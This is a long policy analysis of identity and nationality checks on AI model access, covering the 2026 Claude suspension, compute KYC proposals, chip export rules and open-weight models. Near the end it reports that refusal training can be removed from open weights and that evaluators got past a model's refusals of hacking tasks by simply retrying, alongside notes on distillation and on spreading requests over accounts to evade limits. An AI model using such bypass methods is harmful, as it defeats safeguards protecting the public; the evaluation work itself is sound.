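| Internet address | Approximate location | No. Foreigners live in the US and Americans live abroad; a VPN can also disguise the location |
| Driving licence | Name, date of birth, often an address | Usually not. Most US states don't show citizenship on it, and visa holders can get one |
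| Passport | Citizenship of the issuing country | Yes, but a foreign passport doesn't rule out US permanent residence or a second citizenship |

Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* reports that Anthropic accepts driving licences in its identity checks. Even a user who has passed a check may therefore not have shown their nationality.

Blocking by location is much easier than blocking by nationality. A host can look up the country associated with an internet address and refuse the request, although users can get around this with a VPN, which routes traffic through another place. Privacy Pointers' *The Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) explains that this wouldn't have satisfied the order, because a host can't tell from an address whether a developer in Texas is a citizen or a visa holder. A location block would also have shut out Americans travelling abroad, whom the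 order didn't cover.

API access makes nationality limits harder to enforce, because one company's key may serve employees of many nationalities or customers who use its app. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that controls might have to cover internal tools and autonomous agents that call the model. Even if Anthropic had checked every account owner's passport, it would not have known the nationality of these other users. A host that asks only for an email address and a phone code on its free tier would not know the account owner's nationality either.

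In June, Commerce avoided this problem by approving organisations. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for listed entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could check customers against the list without asking where each employee was born.

### False reports of nationality checks

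While the models were still offline, some websites wrongly reported that they had returned. Business Tech Navigator (2026) wrote that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 on 18 June with "nationality-based AI access controls", and advised software architects to prepare for identity checks. Tech Jacks Solutions corrected a similar story of its own on 22 June in *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026), noting that Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) also withdrew an article claiming that API access had returned on 19 June.

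Reports also conflict on whether Anthropic wrote its July identity policy in response to the order. Techzine (2026) suggested that the company might want identity checks so it could bring the models back, and said Anthropic had not answered its questions. it-daily's *Claude Users Face Mandatory ID Verification* (2026) stated outright that Anthropic was building a way to comply with export restrictions. Neither outlet offered direct evidence for its explanation.

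The order almost certainly did not prompt Anthropic's policy. Anthropic published the policy on 8 June, four days before the order, according to PPC Land (2026). Gizmodo traces the plans further back, to a December announcement about under-age users and the introduction of ID checks in April. It also quotes an Anthropic engineer, Thariq Shihipar, who said the change was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout". The policy doesn't cover API customers, so it couldn't have solved the problem of sorting them by nationality. Fable 5 also returned a week before the policy took effect. Anthropic could still use ID checks to help enforce a future order.

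### Should providers know users' nationality in advance?

Some lawyers concluded that providers should find out who their users are before an order arrives. Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* (2026) argues that the shutdown would have been "dramatically smaller" if Anthropic had collected users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. Steptoe says global firms may have to base staff access to tools on citizenship instead of role.

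Advance verification would have let Anthropic keep serving the Americans it could identify, but every foreign national would still have lost access. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it would have needed proof of nationality from all of them in case such an order came. Citizens without passports would have had to find other proof or lose access too. The records would also need updating, because a visa holder can become a permanent resident. As Privacy Pointers notes, the provider would then have to protect a large store of sensitive documents.

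Being so well prepared could also encourage further orders. Chamberlain Hrdlicka warns that a government that has found such a quick way to shut down a model "will be very tempted" to use it again, and Hoefer warns that each enforcement decision becomes a precedent. Nationality data would make further orders easier to sustain, because part of the opposition in June came from Americans who had lost access themselves. Legion LegalTech sued because it had lost a model it used in its product, and security leaders complained in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Rozenshtein thought the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the US AI industry.

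If Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreigners, that pressure would have been weaker. The government might have kept the order longer, or issued narrower ones against citizens of particular countries. This is a prediction from a single case, whereas the harm to American users in June happened. But a provider that collects nationality to protect its domestic customers should expect its foreign customers to bear more of the risk.

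An anonymous credential that proved only US citizenship or permanent residence would reduce the loss of privacy from a nationality check, but it would also make an order limiting access by nationality cheaper and easier to carry out.

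## Do know-your-customer rules for computing power reach API users?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for computing power mostly do not reach API users. KYC rules require a business to identify its customers and watch for suspicious use. Researchers and US officials have proposed them for companies that rent out computing power, and they would make an order like the one Anthropic received in June easier to carry out. But the proposals target customers who could train a powerful model, while someone with a free API key only gets answers from a model that another company has trained and runs.

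### What KYC requires of banks

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking. In the United States they rest on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress strengthened after the attacks of September 2001. According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), a bank must identify each customer and, if the customer is a company, the people who own or control it (its beneficial owners). It must also examine risky customers more closely, keep monitoring accounts and report suspicious activity to the government.

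Regulators didn't enforce the law's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so customers avoided the reports by splitting larger sums across several accounts or days. Lawyers call this structuring, and it is now a crime. Spreading API requests over many accounts to stay under a host's limit is much the same.

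Compliance is also expensive for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, or roughly $150 per adult.

### Egan and Heim's proposal for cloud companies

Developers who need thousands of chips often rent them from a cloud company. In 2023, US cloud companies had no duty to verify these customers' identities, and Egan and Heim proposed requiring them to do so.

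The duty would apply only above a threshold, measured in the total calculations a customer runs. The two researchers suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which would have covered only a handful of models at the time. A cloud company can work out this total from its bills, because it charges for each chip by the hour and knows the chip's speed. It could set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off a customer who reached it without completing the check.

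A customer would supply proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and ID numbers of its key staff and beneficial owners. It would also say in general terms what it wanted the computing power for. The cloud company would check these details against public registers, keep records, and report to the government only those customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Examples include a company on the US Entity List (foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions), one with unclear funding, or one asking for far more computing power than the leading models need. Because every customer would have to be a legal entity, the check might also stop an AI agent from renting machines for itself.

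Egan and Heim preferred this to banning Chinese customers from American clouds. A cloud company can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment, whereas a seller can't take back an exported one. A ban would take business from American companies and push Chinese developers towards their own chips or other suppliers.

The proposal's weak point is that a bill shows how much computing a customer used but not its purpose. Running a popular model can occupy as many chips as training one, and some cloud companies sell "confidential computing", which keeps even the provider from seeing a customer's data. The proposal relies on clues such as how the customer wants the chips connected. It covers developing models but not running them (inference), although it says that overseeing inference might become a policy tool later.

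### Renting a machine and buying an answer

The US standards agency NIST divides cloud services by how much the customer controls. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), customers rent raw computing power and run whatever software they like on it, including software that trains a model. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider manages the machines and customers build their own applications on them. With software as a service (SaaS), customers use a finished program.

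A model API is closest to the last of these. The user chooses a model and writes a prompt, and the host's software does the rest. No prompt can make the host's chips train a new model. Some hosts also sell fine-tuning, in which a customer uploads examples and the host adjusts a copy of the model to match them. Fine-tuning gives the customer more control, but it is a separate service from answering prompts.

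This distinction determines whether the first US attempt at a KYC rule for cloud providers would have applied to free API users. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to require American IaaS companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large models. Commerce proposed a rule combining the two in January 2024.

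The proposal would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account. Corporate customers would also have had to name their beneficial owners. American providers would have had to make sure their foreign resellers ran similar checks, and drop those that didn't. They would also have had to tell Commerce when a transaction with a foreign customer could result in the training of a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. Biden's order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations for such models and a minimum size for the computing cluster.

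Commerce took comments until the end of April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but he left the 2021 order in place. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that the Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. This also suggests that no general duty to report exists.

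The 2024 proposal's definition of IaaS included complimentary and trial offers, so free use would not have been exempt. But the customer also had to be able to "deploy and run software that is not predefined", which a person who sends prompts to models in NVIDIA's or Groq's catalogue can't do. The duty on resellers would not have covered OpenRouter's ordinary business either, since it resells model responses rather than access to computing infrastructure.

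Some free API users might have faced the check because their accounts also included other services. Cloudflare's customers can use the same account to call AI models and to run their own code on its network. If hosting that code counted as IaaS, a foreign student who signed up only for the models could have had to give the same details as a company renting servers.

### How much computing does one free account use?

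A language model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses to produce a token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, so each token takes about 7.4 × 10^10 operations.

At 40 requests a minute, the nonstop account described earlier receives 115.2 million tokens a day, so its daily use is:

115.2 million × 7.4 × 10^10 ≈ 8.5 × 10^18 operations

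At that rate, the account would need about 32,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. The table applies the same computation per token to other usage levels described earlier, although OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of these models.

| Use of computing power | Operations | Time for one account at 40 requests a minute |
|---|---|---|
| One answer of 2,000 tokens | 1.5 × 10^14 | 1.5 seconds |
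| The 5,000 answers that the Shanghai researchers selected | 7.4 × 10^17 | 2 hours |
| The 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's affiliates | 4.3 × 10^21 | 500 days |
| Training DeepSeek's V3 | About 3 × 10^24 | About 1,000 years |
| Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 10^25 | 3,200 years |
| Threshold in Biden's 2023 order | 10^26 | 32,000 years |

The calculation leaves out the computation needed to process the prompt. If prompts were ten times as long as the answers, as they can be with coding agents, the account would use about 11 times as much computation and would need 2,900 years to reach 10^26. A model with ten times as many active parameters would shorten that to 290 years. Long conversations also require more computation, because the model has to relate each new token to everything before it. But hardly any account runs at its limit all day, and one making 20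 requests a day would need 2,880 times as long as one that did.

A threshold designed for training runs will never catch a single free user, and it can miss important training runs as well. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of 10^26 operations, yet the company built its R1 reasoning model on V3. Egan and Heim foresaw that more efficient methods might require a lower threshold and wanted the government to review it regularly.

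### The rule on rented chips since November 2026

A US rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026 as an export control on chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain data centres. The requirement applies if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

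Those companies already needed a licence to buy such chips, but they could rent them abroad without one because the bureau had treated cloud computing as outside export controls since 2009. The new rule narrows that position but does not abandon it, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

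"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. NVIDIA's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. DeepSeek reported training V3 with 2.8 million hours of computing on a similar chip, which 760 chips could supply in five months. The rule therefore applies to projects much smaller than a run of 10^26 operations.

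The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and run as one, which makes it harder to avoid by splitting the work. It also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies after receiving the chips. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempts recommendation systems, such as those online shops use. It expects data centres to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that exporters now also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned companies that file monthly reports.

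The rule probably doesn't cover a developer in Shanghai who has a free key from an American host. It concerns companies, and the developer may not belong to one. The host's chips may never have left the United States, in which case there was no export to license. The developer also uses far too little computing power to meet the threshold. An account running at 40 requests a minute averages about 99 trillion operations a second, a tenth of an H100's peak. Chips that answer prompts often run well below their peak, so an account might occupy a whole H100. Even then, a single company would need about 760 such accounts running without pause to reach the threshold.

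The largest copying campaign that Anthropic has reported would also have fallen below the threshold. On the same assumptions, its 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days would have occupied about 11 chips, or about 120 if the prompts were ten times as long as the answers. Even the higher figure would reach 760 chips only if Claude needed at least six times as much computing per token as V3. A limit on computing power would probably miss this kind of copying even if BIS treated an API's answers as computing power.

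It is debatable whether these rules reach API users. BIS includes "direct or indirect access" to computing power and is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them. That could cover a host that rents chips in Malaysia and sells a Chinese company millions of answers a day. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese companies separate. If BIS counts all of a host's Chinese customers together, the host will need to know which accounts belong to Chinese companies. It might start by asking business customers for registration papers, but it would have little reason to ask a student with a free key.

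### Would an act of Congress change this?

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on remote access. In January, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce require licences for remote use of controlled items and impose penalties, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced their own version in December 2025, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that the measure was still moving through Congress at the end of July.

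Its supporters may soon get part of what they want by another route. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes language backed by McCormick on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. As Faisal describes it, this language concerns access to chips rather than to a model's answers.

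The House and Senate versions of the Remote Access Security Act would affect API users very differently. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares them in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. The Senate version covers only infrastructure as a service (rented computing resources), so it leaves out anyone who just sends prompts. The House version appears to include software services, so it could give the Commerce Department clear authority over access to American AI models.

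IAPS recommends adding platform services to the Senate version, because a Chinese company could use one to train a model without renting bare machines. Its suggested wording would cover managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. A customer who sends a prompt probably isn't operating the model in the ordinary sense, since the host does that. But Commerce could read "operate" more broadly, so a legislator who wants to exclude ordinary API users should define it.

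Even the House version would only give Commerce the power to make rules, and Commerce would still have to decide which models to control and who needs a licence. In November it removed the only category in its control list that covered the weights of closed AI models, a category it had never enforced. IAPS sees a possible benefit in addressing model access openly, because Congress could set limits on it and the government would have less need to stretch other powers, as it did in June.

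The main concern behind these bills is computing power on a much larger scale than free API use. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase their total supply of advanced computing power by about 60%. Using that much would take 670,000 free accounts, each making 40 requests a minute day and night.

### Why a small amount of inference can matter

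A threshold on operations makes some sense for training, where the count is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, but the number of operations used to generate an answer is a poor guide to how much harm the answer can do. A soup recipe and a working piece of malware can both be 2,000 tokens long. Generating either takes about 1.5 × 10^14 operations, which an H100 at full speed would finish in less than a fifth of a second.

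Someone who calls a model also benefits from the computing power used to train it. A developer who collects 5,000 good answers from a frontier model has used almost no computing power, but the answers may contain methods that took the model's owner 10^25 operations or more to produce. This is why distillation, which trains another model on such answers, takes so little computing power, and why a rule based on the customer's operations doesn't catch it.

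Some specialised models can be dangerous even though neither training nor running them takes much computing power. Egan and Heim acknowledge that their threshold would not cover these models, and cite a 2022 experiment by Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company. The researchers usually had their software penalise toxic molecules. When they had it reward toxicity instead, it generated 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, including some known chemical weapons. They did not make any of the molecules, which would have been much harder than listing them. The software ran on the company's own server, so no KYC rule for large cloud customers would have applied to the experiment.

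Lowering the threshold enough to catch such cases would not help much, because it would also catch many harmless projects. Egan and Heim argue that this would produce too much information to be useful, and they leave these risks to other safeguards.

### Rules based on the model or the service

Another approach is to base the check on what a model can do, regardless of how much a person uses it. Among general AI laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to this. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk.

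The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes ways to do this. One is to release a model in stages, first giving API access only to vetted users and then widening it as monitoring shows how people use the model. OpenAI's graded access to its cyber models would fit this description. Signing the code is voluntary, and signatories can choose other safeguards, so the code does not require anyone to check users' identities. For free users, staged access would usually mean getting a new model later or getting a version with stronger safeguards.

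Companies that sign the code also agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models, with some exceptions, and not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith. This goes further than the American companies' research grants, which leave researchers subject to ordinary enforcement, but the commitment helps only the evaluators a company accepts.

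China has gone furthest in requiring identity checks on ordinary users. Its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover software that generates text, images, audio or video. Companies that offer such services must verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile number, an identity-card number or a company's registration code. China's 2023 measures on generative AI services expressly cover services offered to the public through an API. The draft of those measures repeated the identity-check requirement and the final version left it out, but the deep-synthesis rules still apply.

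In China, a phone code can serve as an identity check because SIM registration lets the authorities connect the number to a name. The duty to check identity applies regardless of how capable the model is or how much a person uses it. It is meant to make people answerable for what they generate, including political speech that would be legal in many other countries. The rule shows that a government can require identification for everyday AI use, but users are then no longer anonymous to the state.

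Proposals for biological AI tools are much narrower. These tools can predict how a protein folds or suggest new genetic sequences. Some need little computing power, so Biden's 2023 order set a lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Biosecurity groups, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative, have proposed "managed access", in which developers of risky tools would check who users are and whether they have a legitimate reason to use them.

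Many companies that make DNA to order screen both the sequence and the customer before shipping, since a design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. A biological tool's developer could similarly ask for a university affiliation or a biosafety approval. Such checks would be manageable because the tools have few expert users, but students, independent scientists and researchers in poorer countries would find them hardest to pass. Many of these tools also come from university laboratories, which have no staff to vet strangers. Institutions could vouch for their own members, but this would disadvantage unaffiliated researchers, as the companies' grants already do.

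### What would KYC cost on a free tier?

Egan and Heim answer the cost objection by pointing out that the rules would affect few customers. They cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million. If checking such a customer took $10,000 of staff time, it would add 0.02% to the bill. Customers that large usually negotiate with a sales team anyway, and the cloud company already wants to know they can pay.

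That answer doesn't carry over to free API users, who are numerous and pay nothing. Someone who used Cloudflare's whole free allowance every day would receive about $40 worth of computing a year. If the company spent as much on checking that person as banks spend per American adult, the check would cost almost four times that. A simple document check would be much cheaper, since banks' spending also covers monitoring and large corporate customers. But a legal duty usually means keeping records, hearing appeals and facing penalties for mistakes, and a company might prefer to close its free tier.

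Know-your-customer rules would also intrude less on the privacy of large cloud customers than on that of API users. A cloud company can apply a training threshold by counting chip-hours, without reading customers' data. The number of requests an API user makes reveals little about harm, so a host that wants to find misuse has to read the prompts. If the law required the host to store users' names with their prompts, a leak would show who asked what. A government might also demand the records for reasons unrelated to safety.

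Supporters of wider checks could reply that the 2021 order pointed to a compromise. Egan and Heim suggest light identification for every IaaS customer and a thorough investigation only above their threshold. Similarly, a host could ask for a phone number from users of ordinary models and an identity document from users of the most dangerous ones. This would spare most free users the document check, since they can't reach the strongest closed models. But it would depend on the host's judgement of which models are dangerous, which can be wrong when a model is new.

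Evasion is a problem with both large customers and API users, but the proposed remedy suits large customers better. A developer could divide a training run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small part. Egan and Heim suggest that the companies compare customer lists through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the entries the lists share. US competition law might restrict such cooperation, though regulators have said that sharing information about cyber threats is generally acceptable. A match would be a useful warning among a few dozen frontier developers, but it would mean little among millions of API users, because honest developers often hold keys from several hosts to compare models.

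Egan and Heim also expect that American rules alone would drive some customers to countries with lighter rules. They recommend an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards for banks and lists countries that fail to meet them. The United States could support such a body by threatening to withhold chips. That threat matters to a developer who needs thousands of chips in one place, because few data centres outside American influence can supply them. It matters less to a free API user, who needs perhaps a fraction of one chip and can switch to a host in another country within minutes.

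## Do checks on users matter when the model can be downloaded?

Most models in the free catalogues are open-weight, so someone turned away by one host can use the same model through another, or download it and run it themselves. NVIDIA, for example, labels Moonshot's Kimi K3 both "Downloadable" and "Free Endpoint". One could argue that NVIDIA's phone check therefore inconveniences honest users and does little to protect the public.

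The fact that people can download some models is a strong objection to checks on users, but downloading a model is much easier than running it. The largest open-weight models need hardware that few people own.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the model's catalogue entry. It uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so the computer has to hold them all in memory. Moonshot publishes the parameters in a 4-bit format, which takes half a byte for each:

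memory = parameters × bytes per parameter = 2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 GB

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the actual file size as 1.56 TB. The format also needs scaling factors, and Moonshot probably keeps some parts of the model at higher precision.

A good laptop has perhaps 32 GB of memory. A server with eight of NVIDIA's recent B300 data-centre chips has 2,304 GB (288 GB per chip), which leaves about 740 GB for conversations in progress once the model is loaded. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, recommends such a server and gives a single command to start the model on it. Eight of the older B200 chips have only 1,440 GB, which is too little to hold the model, so a user needs 16 of them.

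The cloud company Runpod charged $8.99 an hour for each B300 in early November 2026, so a server with eight cost about $72 an hour, $1,700 a day or $52,000 for 30 days. Thunder Compute, another cloud company, listed rates from $7.10 to $17.80 in October, which would put the server at $57 to $142 an hour. Kimi K3 also runs on older chips. On 28 July, the day after Moonshot released the weights, Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, and the model was taking requests eleven minutes after the software started.

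Kimi K3 is an extreme case. The table compares it with smaller models from the free catalogues, assuming 4-bit weights for all of them and Runpod's prices.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold it | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30 billion | 15 GB | A gaming graphics card with 24 GB | None, if the user owns one |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 60 GB | One H100 | About $3.50 |
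| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 276 GB | Two B300s | $18 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB (files: 1,560 GB) | Eight B300s | $72 |

### Whom a check can stop

A check can't cost a person more than the next-best way of getting the same model, because they can switch to that instead. For Kimi K3, the next-best way is usually a paid host. Willison found seven such hosts on OpenRouter on the day of the release, most of them charging $15 per million output tokens.

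The next table compares the routes for answers of 2,000 tokens. It assumes that NVIDIA's usual limit of 40 requests a minute applies to Kimi K3, which NVIDIA hasn't confirmed. The paid price excludes the cost of prompts. The rented server is assumed to take half an hour to download and start the model, then write 64 answers at once at 50 tokens a second each, or 3,200 tokens a second in total. That total is probably conservative, since SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports about 49,000 tokens a second on eight chips at the same speed per user, although its figure appears to include prompts.

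| Answers wanted | Free key | Paid host | Rented server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0, 2.5 minutes | $3 | $37, half an hour |
| 5,000 | $0, 2 hours | $150 | $98, under 1.5 hours |
| 1,000,000 | $0, 17 days | $30,000 | $12,500, about a week |

Someone who wants a few dangerous answers can buy them from a paid host for very little money, so a strict check on the free tier will mostly send that person there. The payment may leave a trace that a free account wouldn't, which is of some use to investigators.

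The free key is worth much more to someone who wants a million answers. Buying a phone verification code at the average US price adds 26 cents to that person's costs, though a check could in principle add thousands of dollars. A spammer doesn't need Kimi K3, because a small model running on a gaming graphics card can write passable emails for hours.

An organised group that can spend $1,000 on an attack has even less reason to care about the price of a phone code. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 test in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 attacked Firefox. The model took security fixes that the browser's developers had published but users hadn't yet received, and turned them into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The same money would rent the eight-chip server for 14 hours.

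That leaves people who lack both the money to pay a host and the skill to run a model themselves. Some of them mean harm, but many are students and hobbyists, who benefit most from free tiers. A host still has a reason to check them, since bulk accounts use up its capacity whether or not the model is available elsewhere. The host can also see what its users do while they are connected, but if a strict check pushes a criminal onto a private server, nobody else sees the prompts.

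### How long a closed model stays scarce

Checks matter more for closed models, because a refused user can't download the weights. But an open-weight model of similar ability usually follows within months. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on an index that combines many tests, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had put the lag at about three months.

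The lag is longer on other tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private results may be the better guide because developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not.

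The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has directly compared models' hacking abilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch's October 2026 figure for the lag in cyber abilities, based on GLM-5.3, was six to seven months.

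The answer depends heavily on the skill, as Kimi K3 shows. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 in a test of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models at hacking.

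If these lags hold, an identity check on a closed model keeps a given cyber ability scarce for roughly four to seven months. Free access can follow soon after the weights are released. NVIDIA added Kimi K3 to its catalogue on 20 August, 24 days after Moonshot released the weights. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware caught up with the frontier within a year, so users may eventually not need a host.

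A delay of several months is still useful if defenders get the closed model early and use the time to repair their software. It is much less useful if the flaws are in hospital equipment that nobody will update for years. The forecast is also uncertain, as AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. And if distillation contributes as much to Chinese models as US officials believe, better controls on closed models' accounts could lengthen the delay.

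### Moving to the most lenient host

A person refused by one host can try many others. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, listed 32 companies that rent out models on shared GPUs, six that use their own chips and three decentralised networks, along with 13 model developers. All had an API that the public could sign up for without an invitation, though not necessarily for free. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that 24 of the 29 providers in their sample offered at least one DeepSeek model.

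Software can search for free access on a user's behalf. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) identified 513 open-source projects that draw free inference from 64 AI services, with an average of about three routes per project. A project with three routes can keep working when one host tightens its rules.

Suppose ten hosts offer the same model for free, and each has 1,000 unwanted accounts. Nine of them introduce a document check. If 80% of the people behind those accounts move to the tenth host and the rest give up, the tenth host now has 8,200 unwanted accounts. The total has fallen by 18%, but the tenth host has about eight times as many as before. It must then buy more chips, make honest users wait, introduce the same check or close its free tier. One host's stricter check can therefore make access harder across the market even though it stops little abuse. The 80%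 is a guess, because nobody appears to have measured how many refused users move.

Differences in hosts' sign-up checks are better documented than differences in their safeguards. Groq asks for no payment card, while NVIDIA's users report a phone check. Li and colleagues mention "safety wrappers", the filters a host puts around a model, as one reason the same model can behave differently at different hosts. They measured price, speed and reliability, but not how often each host blocks harmful requests. A study that sent the same forbidden prompts to the same model at twenty hosts would show how much users gain by switching hosts after a refusal.

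### A common standard for hosts

If all hosts applied the same checks, users could not avoid them by switching hosts. GitHub and the nonprofit Partnership on AI (2024) explored a related idea in an April 2024 workshop on which safeguards each company involved in an open model, from the developer to the host, could apply.

Developers might be able to enforce a standard through licences like Moonshot's for Kimi K3. Willison reports that companies selling access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially if their revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months. A developer could make abuse monitoring a condition of such an agreement, much as Anthropic does with the cloud companies that sell Claude. The blog Interconnected argues that the contracts also expose Moonshot to American law, which would give US regulators some influence over an open-weight model from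 China.

But the licence exempts small hosts, which can least afford a compliance team and may be the most lenient. It also doesn't cover earlier models that developers released on looser terms, and a criminal with a private copy can ignore it. Governments have not addressed these gaps. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

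A standard would work best against people who want free access and can't afford an alternative. Under a strict standard, these same people would have no other option if a check rejected them by mistake.

### Checks on people who rent hardware

A person who runs Kimi K3 alone will probably rent the chips, so a government could require the company renting them out to identify its customers. The proposals for infrastructure providers mostly wouldn't cover this person, because the proposals target training runs. Eight B300 chips, each running at its peak speed of 15,000 trillion operations a second, would take about 26 years to reach 10^26 operations. Eight chips also provide only 4% of the computing power that triggers the November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' remote access.

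A light identity check on every customer would cover this renter. It would change how companies like Runpod work, since customers can currently rent B300s there without talking to a salesperson. A criminal who had shown a passport would have reason to worry about an investigation after an attack, but a foreign intelligence service would avoid the check by using a front company or its own chips.

A hardware company that knew a renter's name still wouldn't know what the model was writing. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that monitoring customers who run their own models might require advances in confidential computing, so that software could look for misuse without exposing the data to the provider. It says that even then, monitoring on the necessary scale would probably not be legal or commercially viable. Neither identity checks nor monitoring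 by hardware companies would affect someone running a 30-billion-parameter model on a gaming card at home.

### Safeguards inside the model

Safeguards built into a model's weights stay with the model whoever hosts it. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. AISI's testers seldom needed to do so. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, they got past the refusal by retrying a few times.

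Removing dangerous material from the training data is more promising, because the model never learns what an attacker wants to recover. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, describes a study that filtered out text about biological hazards. The filtered models resisted harmful retraining about ten times better than models protected by earlier methods that added safeguards after training.

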